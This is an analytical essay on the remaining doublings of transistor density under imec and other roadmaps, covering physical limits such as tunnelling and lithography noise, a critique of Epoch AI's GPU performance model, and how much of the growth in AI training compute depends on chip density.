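Unlike a natural growth process, Moore's law depended on people who knew the curve and tried to stay on it. From the 1990s, industry roadmaps set out what each generation of chips should achieve and when, so that suppliers of lasers, chemicals and machines could be ready on time. Many writers therefore call the law a self-fulfilling prophecy. Denning (2017) considers this too weak an explanation for more than fifty years of growth, especially since whole computer systems and markets, not only chips, have grown exponentially. Clock speed supports that objection, because its growth slowed even though the industry had a roadmap for it too.

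But targets can make a trend look healthier than it is. A company that falls behind schedule can hire more engineers, and if it catches up, the density data won't show its difficulties. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured this effort in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing semiconductor companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers, and found that it had risen by a factor of 18 since 1971. They took density growth as constant over that time at about 35% a year, which is a doubling every two years. Each researcher was therefore contributing about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate, a decline of nearly 7% a year. The exact factor is disputable, because companies also spend research money on things other than density.

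The first view predicts this kind of gradual slowdown, but it happened in research productivity, so a chart of transistor density would not show it. An observer using Bloom's method in 1999, decades into the trend, could have seen it. But the slowdown can't be used to predict when the trend will end, because that depends on how long companies are willing to keep increasing their spending.

Growth in transistor density can slow without approaching a ceiling. Research effort rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling needed roughly 14% more researchers than the one before to keep the same pace. If companies stopped adding researchers and this relationship held, each doubling would take about 14% longer than the last. If the first took two years, the tenth would take nearly seven. The growth rate would fall steadily, as it does on the way to a plateau, but density would eventually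 exceed any given level unless transistors reached a physical size limit.

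## How many doublings of transistor density remain

Transistors have a physical size limit, since no part of one can be smaller than an atom. An engineer who knew the size of the smallest workable transistor could calculate how many doublings of density remain without using the growth record.

### From a size limit to a count

Suppose some part of a transistor has a size d today and stops working below a size d_min. If everything else on the chip shrinks in proportion, each transistor can become shorter by the factor d/d_min and narrower by the same factor, so density can rise by the square of that ratio. Manufacturers can also stack circuits. With L complete layers, each square millimetre of chip carries L times as many transistors. The base-2 logarithm then gives

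remaining doublings = 2·log₂(d/d_min) + log₂ L

A transistor's gate is the part that switches the current on and off. If gates are 12 nanometres long (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and can't usefully be shorter than 6, a single layer of transistors has two doublings of density left. A limit of 3 nanometres leaves four, and a limit of 0.7 leaves about eight. An error of a factor of two in the limit therefore changes the count by two doublings.

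The weak point is the assumption that everything shrinks in proportion. A gate needs insulation on both sides and metal contacts next to it, and these may stop shrinking first. Chip engineers therefore look at the spacing of whole structures. Gate pitch is the distance between the centres of neighbouring gates. Cell height is the height of a standard cell, the ready-made block from which designers assemble logic circuits. Multiplying the two gives an area that tracks logic density fairly well.

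### A count from real pitches

The newest figures come from imec, a Belgian research centre that develops manufacturing methods with TSMC, Intel and others. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* lists the gate pitch and cell height that imec expects for each chip generation, or node. In the node names, A stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre, so A14 means "1.4 nanometres". The second-to-last column is calculated from the footprint, and the last column from the node name, as if the name were a length.

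| Node | Expected | Gate pitch × cell height (nm) | Doublings since N2 | Doublings the name implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | now | 48 × 132 | 0 | 0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 × 115 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 × 98 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 × 80 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 × 64 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 × 50 | 1.7 | 5.5 |

The footprint falls by a factor of 3.2 from N2 to A3, which is 1.7 doublings of density in about twelve years, or about one every seven years. Closer gate spacing accounts for only 0.3 of a doubling, and shorter cells account for the other 1.4.

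Part of that second figure comes from stacking transistors. A logic circuit pairs two kinds of transistor, n-type and p-type, which today sit side by side. imec expects manufacturers to start putting one on top of the other at about A7, in a design called CFET. Ordinary shrinking up to A10 therefore accounts for about 0.6 of a doubling.

The number of doublings left also depends on the starting point. Intel's current process, 18A, belongs to the same generation as N2 but has a gate pitch of 50 nanometres and a cell height of 160 nanometres in its denser version. A3 is 2.0 doublings away from 18A.

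A roadmap shows what engineers plan to build by a certain date, which may be well short of what physics allows. The next table keeps imec's N2 as the starting point and varies the final footprint and the number of complete layers.

| Final footprint (nm) | One layer | Two layers | Eight layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 × 50 (imec's A3) | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 24 × 66 (both dimensions halved) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
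| 12 × 33 (both dimensions quartered) | 4.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |

In 2017 a white paper for the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), a forecast that engineers from across the industry compile for the professional association IEEE, predicted that gate pitch would stop shrinking at 24 nanometres. The current-carrying channel under the gate would be too hard to switch off if it were shorter than about 12 nanometres, and the contact needed about 11 more. *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* (Merritt, 2017) reported that the engineers expected traditional scaling to end by about 2024.

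The predicted limit on channel length was too pessimistic. Intel has since built transistors that perform well with gates only 6 nanometres long, according to its *Systems Foundry for the AI Era*. But gate pitch in 2026 is still twice the predicted minimum of 24 nanometres, and imec doesn't expect it to come close to that minimum by 2038. Shortening the gates doesn't necessarily bring them closer together, because the contacts and insulation between them still take up space.

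### Why "2 nm" is not a length

The smallest distance between the centres of neighbouring wires (the metal pitch) on an N2 chip is 22 nanometres, and nothing on the chip measures 2 nanometres. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) gives the pitch figure and describes the node name as marketing.

The names once followed real dimensions. Each generation's length was about 0.7 times the previous one, which roughly halved the transistor's area, since 0.7 squared is about a half. Manufacturers kept multiplying the name by about 0.7 after the dimensions stopped following, so the names in the first table imply almost exactly one doubling per step as far as A5, and about one and a half from A5 to A3. If the names were lengths, the step from the "3 nm" to the "2 nm" generation would more than double density. But in imec's 2025 roadmap, as summarised in *IMEC Roadmap to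 2A on TechTechPotato* (benb, 2025), metal pitch went from 23 nanometres to 22.

The meaning of a node name can also change between roadmaps. NY CREATES's *Innovations to Enable Future Logic* reproduces an older imec roadmap in which A7 had a gate pitch of 36 to 40 nanometres. A7 now has a gate pitch of 42 nanometres, so a manufacturer could deliver every node on schedule and still fall behind the older forecast.

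### What stops a transistor from shrinking

Several obstacles get in the way, and they limit different parts of the transistor.

One is tunnelling. Electrons behave partly as waves, which fade gradually inside a barrier, so if the barrier is thin enough, some electrons come out on the other side. The share that gets through is roughly proportional to e^(−2κd), where d is the barrier's thickness and κ depends on its height and on the electron's effective mass. For silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator between gate and channel, current rises about tenfold for every 0.2 nanometres that engineers remove. A study from 2000, cited in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, puts the practical minimum thickness at 1.3 nanometres, of which 0.7 is for a perfect layer and at least 0.6 is for the roughness of its two surfaces. The switch to a thicker insulator in 2007 got around this limit, but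 the channel is harder to replace. Once it is only a few nanometres long, electrons tunnel from one end to the other even when the transistor is off.

Leakage sets in earlier, even without tunnelling. A gate turns a transistor off by raising an electrical barrier in the channel. In a short channel, the voltage at the far end lowers this barrier and the gate loses control. Chipmakers have so far responded by surrounding more of the channel with the gate. Since the 2010s the gate has wrapped around three sides of an upright fin, and in the newest chips it completely surrounds each sheet in a stack of thin horizontal sheets. Thinner sheets are easier to switch off, which allows shorter gates, but silicon sheets thinner than about 3 nanometres conduct much less well because electrons scatter off their surfaces. Sheets of other materials, a few atoms thick, may avoid that problem, and imec places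 them at the end of its roadmap.

Random variation gets worse as fewer atoms and photons are involved. A silicon sheet 3 nanometres thick has about 22 layers of atoms, so one layer more or less changes its thickness by 5%. At 0.7 nanometres there are only five layers, so a one-layer difference changes the thickness by 20%.

Printing also introduces random variation. Manufacturers print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and because each EUV photon carries a lot of energy, a given dose contains few photons. At a typical dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, about 2,000 photons land on a square 10 nanometres wide, and the light-sensitive film absorbs perhaps 400. The number absorbed varies randomly by about the square root of 400, which is 20, or 5%. On a square half as wide, the film absorbs about 100 photons, and the variation is 10%. A larger dose reduces this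 variation but takes longer to deliver, so each machine prints fewer wafers per hour. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2023 Update Lithography & Patterning* (2023) projects that the dose must roughly triple over four generations and finds that the industry is on track to need that increase.

Wires get worse as they shrink, whereas transistors used to get better. If a wire becomes 1.4 times narrower and 1.4 times thinner, each millimetre of it has twice the resistance. Electrons in copper also travel about 40 nanometres between collisions, so in a wire 11 nanometres wide they constantly hit the walls, which adds resistance. Some of the recent gains therefore come from better connections. Lammers reports in *Semiconductor Digest* that TSMC cut resistance and capacitance in the lowest wiring of its N2 process by up to 20%. Moving the power supply to the back of the chip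 also helps, because power otherwise has to pass through 15 or more layers of metal, and its wires take up room that signal wires could use.

Finally, heat limits the benefit of higher density. Operating voltages stopped falling when Dennard scaling ended, and an imec engineer quoted in *Keeping Moore's Law going is getting complicated* puts the minimum at about 0.7 volts. Even at constant clock speeds, each doubling of density therefore raises the heat per square millimetre by about 40%, and four doublings would roughly quadruple it. Designers can leave parts of the chip idle or run it more slowly, which lets density keep rising, but the extra transistors then contribute less.

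Tunnelling and leakage limit how far the gate and the channel can shrink. Variation, wiring and heat have no sharp threshold, because engineers can pay for a larger exposure dose, better metal or stronger cooling, so it is hard to say at what size they would stop progress.

### Adding layers

Stacking transistors avoids most limits on their size. In the formula, eight layers add three doublings of density and a hundred layers add 6.6. The first step is to place n-type and p-type transistors on top of each other, which shrank logic circuits by 30 to 50% in Intel's experiments, according to *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*. That adds between half a doubling and one doubling.

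Flash memory shows that hundreds of layers are possible, but its manufacturers can deposit the layers as plain films and then etch holes through many of them at once. Each layer of logic needs its own fine pattern, which adds printing steps and chances of a defect. If 95% of layers come out right and a chip needs all of them, an eight-layer chip works 66% of the time and a hundred-layer chip less than 1% of the time. Testing layers before joining them helps, but only if the factory makes them separately. IEEE's 2023 update says that the planned switch from shrinking to stacking would require defects per printed layer to fall about tenfold with each generation, many times faster than they fall now.

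Heat is another difficulty. A hundred active layers produce a hundred times the heat of one, and that heat has to leave through the same top and bottom surfaces unless engineers run cooling channels through the stack.

Manufacturers can also add transistors to a processor without increasing density. Chip-printing machines can't make a single chip larger than about 800 square millimetres, and the largest AI chips have reached that size. In *How We'll Reach a 1 Trillion Transistor GPU* (2024), Liu and Wong, then TSMC's chairman and chief scientist, expect processors with ten times as many transistors within a decade, mainly by joining several chips in one package. That is 3.3 doublings in transistors per processor, but a processor made of ten chips laid side by side would achieve it with no increase in density.

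### Published estimates

Epoch AI cites a 2021 estimate by the hardware writer Veedrac that density could probably rise another 20- to 100-fold, or 4.3 to 6.6 doublings, depending on how well stacking works. The lower figure is the ratio of the density the IRDS then implied for 2028, about a billion transistors per square millimetre in a single layer, to that of Nvidia's 2021 processors, about 50 million.

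The result depends heavily on the second number. Apple's M1, the densest chip then on sale, had 133 million transistors per square millimetre, which put the same ceiling only 2.9 doublings away. The analysis firm TechInsights estimated in 2025 that TSMC's N2 process can fit about 313 million transistors into a square millimetre of pure logic, which leaves 1.7 doublings. Comparing the average density of a whole chip, including memory, with a limit for pure logic therefore overstates how many doublings remain.

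The upper figure isn't a maximum either. Veedrac also considered a block of a hundred layers, each with the transistor density forecast for 2028. It would hold 2,000 times as many transistors per square millimetre of its base as the Nvidia chips, which is 11 doublings. Such a block is physically possible, but nobody knows how to manufacture one at a useful price.

The billion for 2028 was a forecast based on a wire dimension that the IRDS has since delayed. Earlier editions gave 2028 as the year the finest wires would reach a half-pitch of 8 nanometres (half the distance between their centres), and a later edition gives 2033. There was already a sign of this risk in IEEE (2020), which listed known manufacturing solutions for almost all the line widths in its roadmap, but not for the finest logic wiring due in 2028, 2031 and 2034. The delay is partly because engineers found other ways to save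 area, such as moving the power supply to the back of the chip, so they had less need to narrow the wires. A half-pitch of 8 nanometres is a metal pitch of 16 nanometres, which imec doesn't expect until about the A3 generation, in 2038.

Roadmaps from imec have slipped as well. An earlier one, described by PC Gamer, had A14 in 2027, A10 in 2029 and a node below "0.2 nm" in 2039. The first two dates are now a year or two later. A second imec roadmap from 2026, reported by Wccftech, puts the node below "0.2 nm" in 2046, and its dates refer to the end of development rather than the start of production. All these delays mean the remaining doublings will take longer, but don't change their number.

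According to a more optimistic 2024 forecast on SemiWiki, logic could reach about 1,500 million transistors per square millimetre in ten years if atom-thin materials replace silicon in the channel. That would be 2.3 doublings above N2, compared with the 1.7 doublings imec forecasts for four years later.

TSMC's own density claims cover only its next few processes, and the gains are small. It says that N2 fits at least 15% more transistors on a typical mixed chip than its 3-nanometre predecessor, and that A14 will improve on N2 by about 20%. Those gains are 0.2 and 0.3 doublings, and the second is almost exactly what imec's footprints imply. As of 2025, TSMC planned to start producing A14 in 2028, about three years after N2 (Semiconductor Engineering, 2025). At that rate, density would take more than a decade to double.

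### Epoch AI's model of GPU performance

In 2022 Epoch AI took the count a step further and turned a limit on transistor size into a limit on speed. It studied graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip on which developers train most AI models, using data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. From 21 candidate variables it kept two: the number of cores (the small units that do arithmetic in parallel) and the process size, which is the number in the node name. The fitted equation is

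log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92·log₁₀(cores) − 0.40·log₁₀(process size in nm)

Here FLOP/s means peak speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, excluding newer chips' special circuits for AI. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has 6,912 cores for this arithmetic and is made with a 7-nanometre process. The equation gives it a peak of 1.8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, compared with 1.95 × 10¹³ in Nvidia's specification.

Core count and process size together account for 95% of the variation in performance, but core count alone accounts for 93.6%. This close fit is largely expected, because manufacturers calculate peak speed by multiplying the number of cores by the clock speed and by the two operations that each core completes per clock cycle. Clock speeds have changed little, so most of the variation must come from the core count. The physical limit is on process size, which has a weak direct effect on performance.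 Halving process size raises performance by about a third if the number of cores stays the same.

Epoch AI then projected both variables forward until each reached a limit. It drew limits on process size at random from a distribution meant to have a hard lower bound near 0.7 nanometres and to lie mostly below 3. The distribution's parameters imply a median of 1.5 nanometres and a 95% range from about 0.9 to 3.2, which alone spans 3.7 doublings of density by the counting formula. Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still add cores by building each from fewer transistors. The historical minimum was about 600,000 transistors per core, and the chips used for machine learning needed at least 2.4 million. Epoch AI placed its limit on transistors per core mostly between those figures.

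Each projected path therefore bends twice and then goes flat. In the median case, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and the core count stops rising in 2033. Across a thousand simulated paths, performance plateaus between 2027 and 2035 at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Chips have already reached the lower end of that range. According to their makers' specifications, AMD's MI300X of December 2023 has a 32-bit peak of 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and Nvidia's RTX 5090 of January 2025 has 1.05 × 10¹⁴. The top of the range is 2.6 doublings above the MI300X. The MI300X gets its speed from eight processor chips mounted on top of four others, and Epoch AI stated that its model excluded stacked designs. The RTX 5090 is a fairer test because it is a single chip. Compared with the RTX 3090 of 2020, it implies a doubling every 2.8 years, close to the 2.7 that Epoch AI projected for leading GPUs. The model has therefore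 predicted growth well so far, but this is little evidence of where the plateau lies, because none of the model's limits has taken effect yet. AI developers also care less about 32-bit speed than they did, since they now train mostly with lower-precision numbers.

A more basic problem with the plateau is that it depends on process size, and the process names now planned won't match the dimensions of real transistors. Epoch AI acknowledges that process size seems to be "a made-up term", but uses it because it had closely tracked the smallest dimension of real transistors in the past. If the planned names were real sizes, A14, due in 2028, would already be below the model's median limit, A5 would be below the hard bound, and A3 would be smaller than a silicon atom. Yet by imec's figures, gates on an A3 chip will still be 39 nanometres apart. Read literally, the model has miniaturization ending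 around 2030 because the nominal process size reaches its limit. By then, the real footprint will have shrunk by only about 0.6 of a doubling from N2, and imec expects it to go on shrinking for years. The model therefore probably puts the end of miniaturization too early and assumes that transistors shrink too fast until then.

The choice of 0.7 nanometres is also open to question. Epoch AI collected published limits from 0.5 to 3 nanometres, but these apply to different dimensions, including gate length, fin width and insulator thickness. The 0.7-nanometre bound comes from the width of a single fin in a 2020 prototype. A chip with fins that thin could still have its fins, contacts and wires tens of nanometres apart.

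Epoch AI also ran the projection for typical GPUs instead of the leading ones, and the plateau came later, between 2032 and 2044, and higher, at 3 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The physical limit can't be higher for average chips than for the best ones, so this result is a reason for caution. Epoch AI attributes the difference to the steeper recent growth of typical GPUs, so the projected ceiling depends partly on extrapolated trends and not only on the size of atoms.

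(Epoch AI also converts its ceiling into 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar over three years. But a chip that runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s completes about 10²² FLOP in three years, so those figures appear to be per chip. For a chip that costs $10,000, the range would be 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar.)

### Physics, judgement and cost

Physics settles only a fairly small part of this count. A silicon transistor with a gate much shorter than 3 nanometres would leak too much current to be useful, so if gates are now around 12 nanometres long, a single layer of transistors has at most about four doublings left. New channel materials could add to that, but no transistor can have parts smaller than an atom.

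Most of the gap between the 1.7 doublings in imec's plan and the 6.6 at the top of Veedrac's range comes from engineering judgement. To get from a 3-nanometre gate to a density, someone has to decide how small the contacts, insulation and wires can become, and no law of nature sets those sizes. The number of layers is even less constrained. The gap is a factor of about 30 in final density, which is wide but far narrower than the factor of several thousand that the logistic example gave for a record that ended six doublings below its ceiling.

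The same gap of five doublings amounts to 35 years at the pace of imec's roadmap, compared with ten years at the old pace of one doubling every two years.

Rising costs may end density growth before physics or engineering does. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but press reports put an N2 wafer at around $30,000, compared with about $20,000 for the previous generation. If that is right, a 15% gain in density comes with a 50% rise in wafer price, so each transistor costs about 30% more. Stacking doesn't reverse this, because a second layer of logic costs roughly as much to print as the first. Moore's original curve described the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component. By that standard, growth can end while several more doublings of density remain physically possible.

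## Whether a density ceiling caps training compute

Suppose an engineer has settled how many doublings of transistor density remain, and call that number n. A forecaster might then reason like this:

1. Transistor density has n doublings left.
2. Chip speed follows transistor density.
3. Training compute follows chip speed.
4. Training compute therefore has about n doublings left.

With the 1.7 doublings counted in the previous section for imec's roadmap, this ceiling would be 3.2 times Grok 4's training compute, or about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With the 6.6 doublings at the top of Veedrac's range, it would be about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If the compute of the largest training run grew fivefold a year from July 2025, it would have reached the lower ceiling in April 2026 and would reach the higher one in May 2028.

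The weak spot is the word "follows". Other things being equal, a chip with twice as many transistors can do roughly twice as much arithmetic. But the conclusion needs a stronger claim, which is that chip speed can't double in any other way, and that training compute can't either. Splitting peak speed per chip into its parts shows what else could grow:

training compute = number of chips × area per chip × density × FLOP/s per transistor × share of peak achieved × training time

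A limit on density caps only one of these six factors, so the argument works only if the other five stand still.

Asterisk made a more careful version of the case in 2023. It assumed that training runs couldn't get much longer but didn't cap the number of chips. It concluded that if chip speed stopped rising around 2030, models that stayed on the old trend would need far more chips and cost far more.

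### Speed without density

The speed of Nvidia's A100 varies with the type of arithmetic, even though the chip's density is fixed. Nvidia (2022) lists 19.5 trillion FLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 78 trillion for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, and 312 trillion for 16-bit arithmetic in special matrix units. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic therefore makes this chip four times as fast, and using the matrix units makes it four times as fast again.

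Shorter numbers help because they take up less memory and need simpler circuits. The area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, since every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, as in long multiplication. Halving the digits lets a designer fit several small multipliers in the space of one large one.

Matrix units reduce the share of energy that goes to overhead. Training consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and an ordinary processor has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the inputs for every single multiplication and addition. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), by Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally, gives figures for an older manufacturing process. This overhead uses about 30 picojoules per instruction, while the arithmetic in a simple 16-bit instruction uses 1.5. A matrix instruction has the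 same overhead but does much more arithmetic, which uses 110 picojoules. The overhead therefore falls from twenty times the energy of the arithmetic to about a quarter of it.

Designers can also use more silicon. The A100's single piece of silicon, or die, measures 826 square millimetres, about the largest that chip-printing machines can print. Nvidia therefore built Blackwell, two generations later, from two dies of maximum size, joined so closely that software treats them as one processor.

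Stacked memory helps a chip run closer to its peak speed, without raising that peak, by reducing the time its arithmetic units spend waiting for data. Manufacturers stack memory dies and place the stack next to the processor, with thousands of connections between them. The A100 could move about 1.6 terabytes a second to and from its memory. For Rubin, the 2026 generation, Nvidia claims up to 22 terabytes a second, although its product page lists 19.2.

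Asterisk's article shows how a ceiling based on a single component can fail. It assumed that memory speed would keep growing at its past rate of thirtyfold in twenty years, and calculated that training compute could then grow at most threefold by 2030 and seventeenfold by 2040. By July 2025, Grok 4 had already used about 24 times as much as GPT-4. The article did discuss stacked memory, but expected cost and heat to limit it.

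### Four generations of chips

The table gives the peak speeds of matrix units. It leaves out speeds with sparsity, a technique that skips half the numbers in a grid and doubles the advertised speed, because training rarely uses it.

| | A100 | H100 | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| Transistors (billions) | 54 | 80 | 208 | 336 |
| Dies | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
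| Density (millions per mm²) | 66 | 98 | about 130 | about 210 |
| 16-bit speed (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | 0.31 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 8-bit speed (10¹⁵ operations/s) | 0.62 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 17.5 |
| 4-bit speed (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | – | – | 10 | 35 |
| 16-bit FLOP/s per transistor | 5,800 | 12,500 | 12,000 | 11,900 |

(The A100's 8-bit speed is for whole numbers only, which are of little use in training. The H100 speeds are the preliminary ones Nvidia published in 2022. The Blackwell speeds are half of those that the server maker Exxact lists for the GB200, which carries two GPUs, and the Nvidia product page supplies the Rubin speeds. The densities of Blackwell and Rubin assume 800 square millimetres per die.)

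From the A100 to the H100, transistor density rose by half while 16-bit speed more than tripled. Including the move to 8-bit numbers, Nvidia puts the total gain at about sixfold. It attributes this to 22% more processing blocks, twice the matrix arithmetic per block, another doubling from 8-bit numbers, and clocks about 1.3 times as fast. It credits the new manufacturing process with the extra blocks and faster clocks, which together multiply speed by 1.6, or a quarter of the total gain when measured in doublings.

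Since the H100, however, 16-bit speed per transistor has hardly changed. Blackwell is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 at 16-bit arithmetic and has 2.6 times as many transistors, mostly because it has a second die. Rubin has 1.6 times Blackwell's 16-bit speed and 1.6 times as many transistors on the same number of dies, so speed rose in step with density.

The further gains came in the shorter formats. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, partly because Nvidia doubled the data each matrix unit handles per clock cycle. Nvidia's designers may have preferred to use transistors for short formats, so the flat figure for 16-bit arithmetic isn't proof that designs have stopped improving.

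Over a longer period, density matters less. Dally finds that peak speed for running AI models rose about 5,000-fold from Nvidia's K20X of 2012 to its B200 of 2024. The last column is calculated from the factors.

| Source of the gain, 2012–2024 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers (32 bits to 4) | 32 | 5.0 |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic, such as matrix ones | 12.5 | 3.6 |
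| Manufacturing process | 3 | 1.6 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 1.0 |
| Larger chip area | 2 | 1.0 |

Dally credits the manufacturing process with 1.6 of about 12.2 doublings, or 13%. This split probably understates density's contribution. The K20X had about 13 million transistors per square millimetre and Blackwell has about ten times as many, so density rose by 3.4 doublings, twice what Dally credits to the process. Some of the matrix units in his second row would not have fitted on a 2012 chip. But even if density accounts for all 3.4 doublings, nearly nine came from other sources.

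How to divide those nine is less certain. In The Next Platform's account of an earlier Dally talk, which covered a thousandfold gain, the move from 32 to 8 bits contributed a factor of only 4 and architecture a factor of 100. In the 2024 slides, the same move contributed a factor of 16. In both, the manufacturing process contributed a factor of about 2.5.

### How much of that can continue

These other gains have limits too. Epoch AI thinks that developers have already captured most of the easy gains from shorter numbers and that little or no room remains. The length of a 4-bit number can be halved only twice more, to a single bit.

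Dally is more hopeful and expects another tenfold improvement in efficiency, or 3.3 doublings, from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. His evidence includes a test chip that performs 95.6 trillion operations per joule, whereas The Next Platform puts the H100's generation at about 10 trillion. The test chip used a 5-nanometre process, so smaller transistors don't explain the difference. But the chip covers less than a sixth of a square millimetre, runs models instead of training them, and reached that figure at 0.46 volts, near the bottom of its range, where chips run slowly. A full-size training chip would probably gain much less.

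Training has not fully caught up with the low-precision arithmetic that newer chips support. Epoch AI understands that the major laboratories now widely train with 8-bit numbers. On Rubin, a run that moved from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic could gain up to 3.1 doublings in operations per second on the same chips, if the model still learned well. FLOP counts treat 4-bit and 16-bit operations as equal, so such a run would look almost nine times as large on a chart of training compute, although each operation carries less information.

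Rubin's speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, is within the range where GPU speeds level off in Epoch AI's 2022 model. Rubin's 4-bit training speed is 35 times the top of that range.

### More chips and longer runs

Even if density alone had determined chip speed, training compute would also have depended on the number of chips and the length of the training run. Epoch AI broke down the growth in training compute by fitting a separate exponential trend to each of these three factors. It used 63 models released since 2018, each among the ten largest at the time.

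| Source of growth | Growth per year (10th–90th percentile) | Doublings per year | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× (1.50–1.91) | 0.76 | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× (1.37–1.71) | 0.61 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× (1.36–1.48) | 0.50 | 27% |

Faster chips contributed about a quarter of the growth, and that quarter includes matrix units and shorter numbers as well as density.

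The three rates multiply to 3.65-fold growth a year, somewhat below the 4.17-fold that Epoch AI measured directly for the same models. Developers disclose the number of chips for some models and the length of the run for others, so each trend is based on a slightly different set of models. When Epoch AI used only models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27-fold a year. Epoch AI left out the share of peak speed that runs achieve because it had estimates for only 22 models, in which that share grew about 1.1-fold a year.

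The starting year affects the result for chip speed more than anything else. Starting the data in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the estimated growth in chip speed from 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold a year, probably because Nvidia introduced its first matrix units in 2017. The results also depend on which models are included. Among the five largest models at any time, the use of more chips accounts for 48% of the growth in training compute.

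More chips and faster chips together give hardware growth of 2.4 times a year. Another Epoch AI analysis, *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, reports the same rate for the computing power behind frontier runs.

### The share due to density

Fivefold growth a year is log₂ 5, or 2.32, doublings a year. Density's share of that growth depends on how fast density rises in the chips that developers train on, which differs from how fast it rises in the densest chips on sale. The V100, Nvidia's 2017 AI chip, had 21.1 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres, or 26 million per square millimetre. Rubin, nine years later, is eight times as dense, so density doubled about every three years. From the V100 to the H100, it doubled every 2.6 years.

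Density that doubles every 2.5 to 3 years grows by 0.33 to 0.4 doublings a year, or 14 to 17% of the growth in training compute. If density stopped rising and everything else continued as before, training compute would still grow 3.8- to 4-fold a year (1.92 to 1.99 doublings). The table shows other cases.

| What stops | Doublings lost per year | Growth left per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5.0× |
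| Density, at imec's planned pace | 0.14 | 4.5× |
| Density, doubling every 3 years | 0.33 | 4.0× |
| Density, doubling every 2.5 years | 0.40 | 3.8× |
| All gains in chip speed | 0.50 | 3.5× |
| All gains in chip speed and run length | 1.11 | 2.3× |

A complete halt in density growth would therefore be hard to see in the record of training compute, because the remaining growth of 4.0 times a year would still be at the lower end of Epoch AI's confidence interval for the present rate. The halt would be even harder to detect if density has only been rising at imec's planned pace.

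### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

The years from 2020 to 2025 provide a test of whether training compute follows density, because density on the densest chips rose by only about 35%, or 0.4 of a doubling. If training compute had grown in proportion to density since May 2020, the largest run of 2025 would have used about 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, but GPT-4 had already used fifty times that much in 2023.

By Epoch AI's estimates, training compute rose about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4. If the Grok 4 estimate is double the true figure, the increase is still 800-fold. Leaving Grok 4 out, the increase from GPT-3 to Grok 3 is 1,100-fold.

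The 35% figure understates the rise in density between GPT-3 and Grok 4, because it compares the best chips of 2020 with the best of 2025. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s, which were three years old and made with a process that was not the densest even when they came out. Epoch AI expresses Grok 4's training in H100-hours, and the H100 is 3.8 times as dense as the V100. Density therefore rose by 1.9 doublings between the two runs, well over four times as many as the leading-edge comparison suggests, because AI chips were catching up with phone and laptop chips.

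The V100 and H100 have almost the same area, which makes it simple to separate the sources of growth. The V100's 16-bit peak is 125 trillion FLOP/s, an eighth of the H100's.

| Source of growth, GPT-3 to Grok 4 | Factor | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 3.8 | 1.9 | 18% |
| FLOP/s per transistor | 2.1 | 1.1 | 10% |
| More chips, longer runs, better use of each chip | about 200 | 7.7 | 72% |

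Density accounts for 18% of the doublings, close to the sixth calculated from growth rates, and for nearly two thirds of the gain in speed per chip. So the claim that chip speed follows density was roughly right over these five years, and the argument failed mainly because developers used many more chips for much longer. But AI chips can't repeat this catching up in density. Rubin already uses a 3-nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, and that is only one generation behind the densest available.

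### What density does for the other factors

The calculation of 3.8 to 4 times a year holds everything except density fixed, and a defender of the argument can fairly object to that. Companies can buy and power more chips partly because each generation does more arithmetic per dollar and per joule. If rising density contributes to those gains, a halt in density growth would also slow the growth in the number of chips.

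The objection is reasonable for energy, because smaller transistors use less energy each time they switch. Epoch AI finds that leading AI chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, and that the B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100. A data centre with a fixed electricity supply can therefore do roughly three times as much computation with B200s. Some of that gain comes from matrix units and number formats with fewer bits rather than from smaller transistors.

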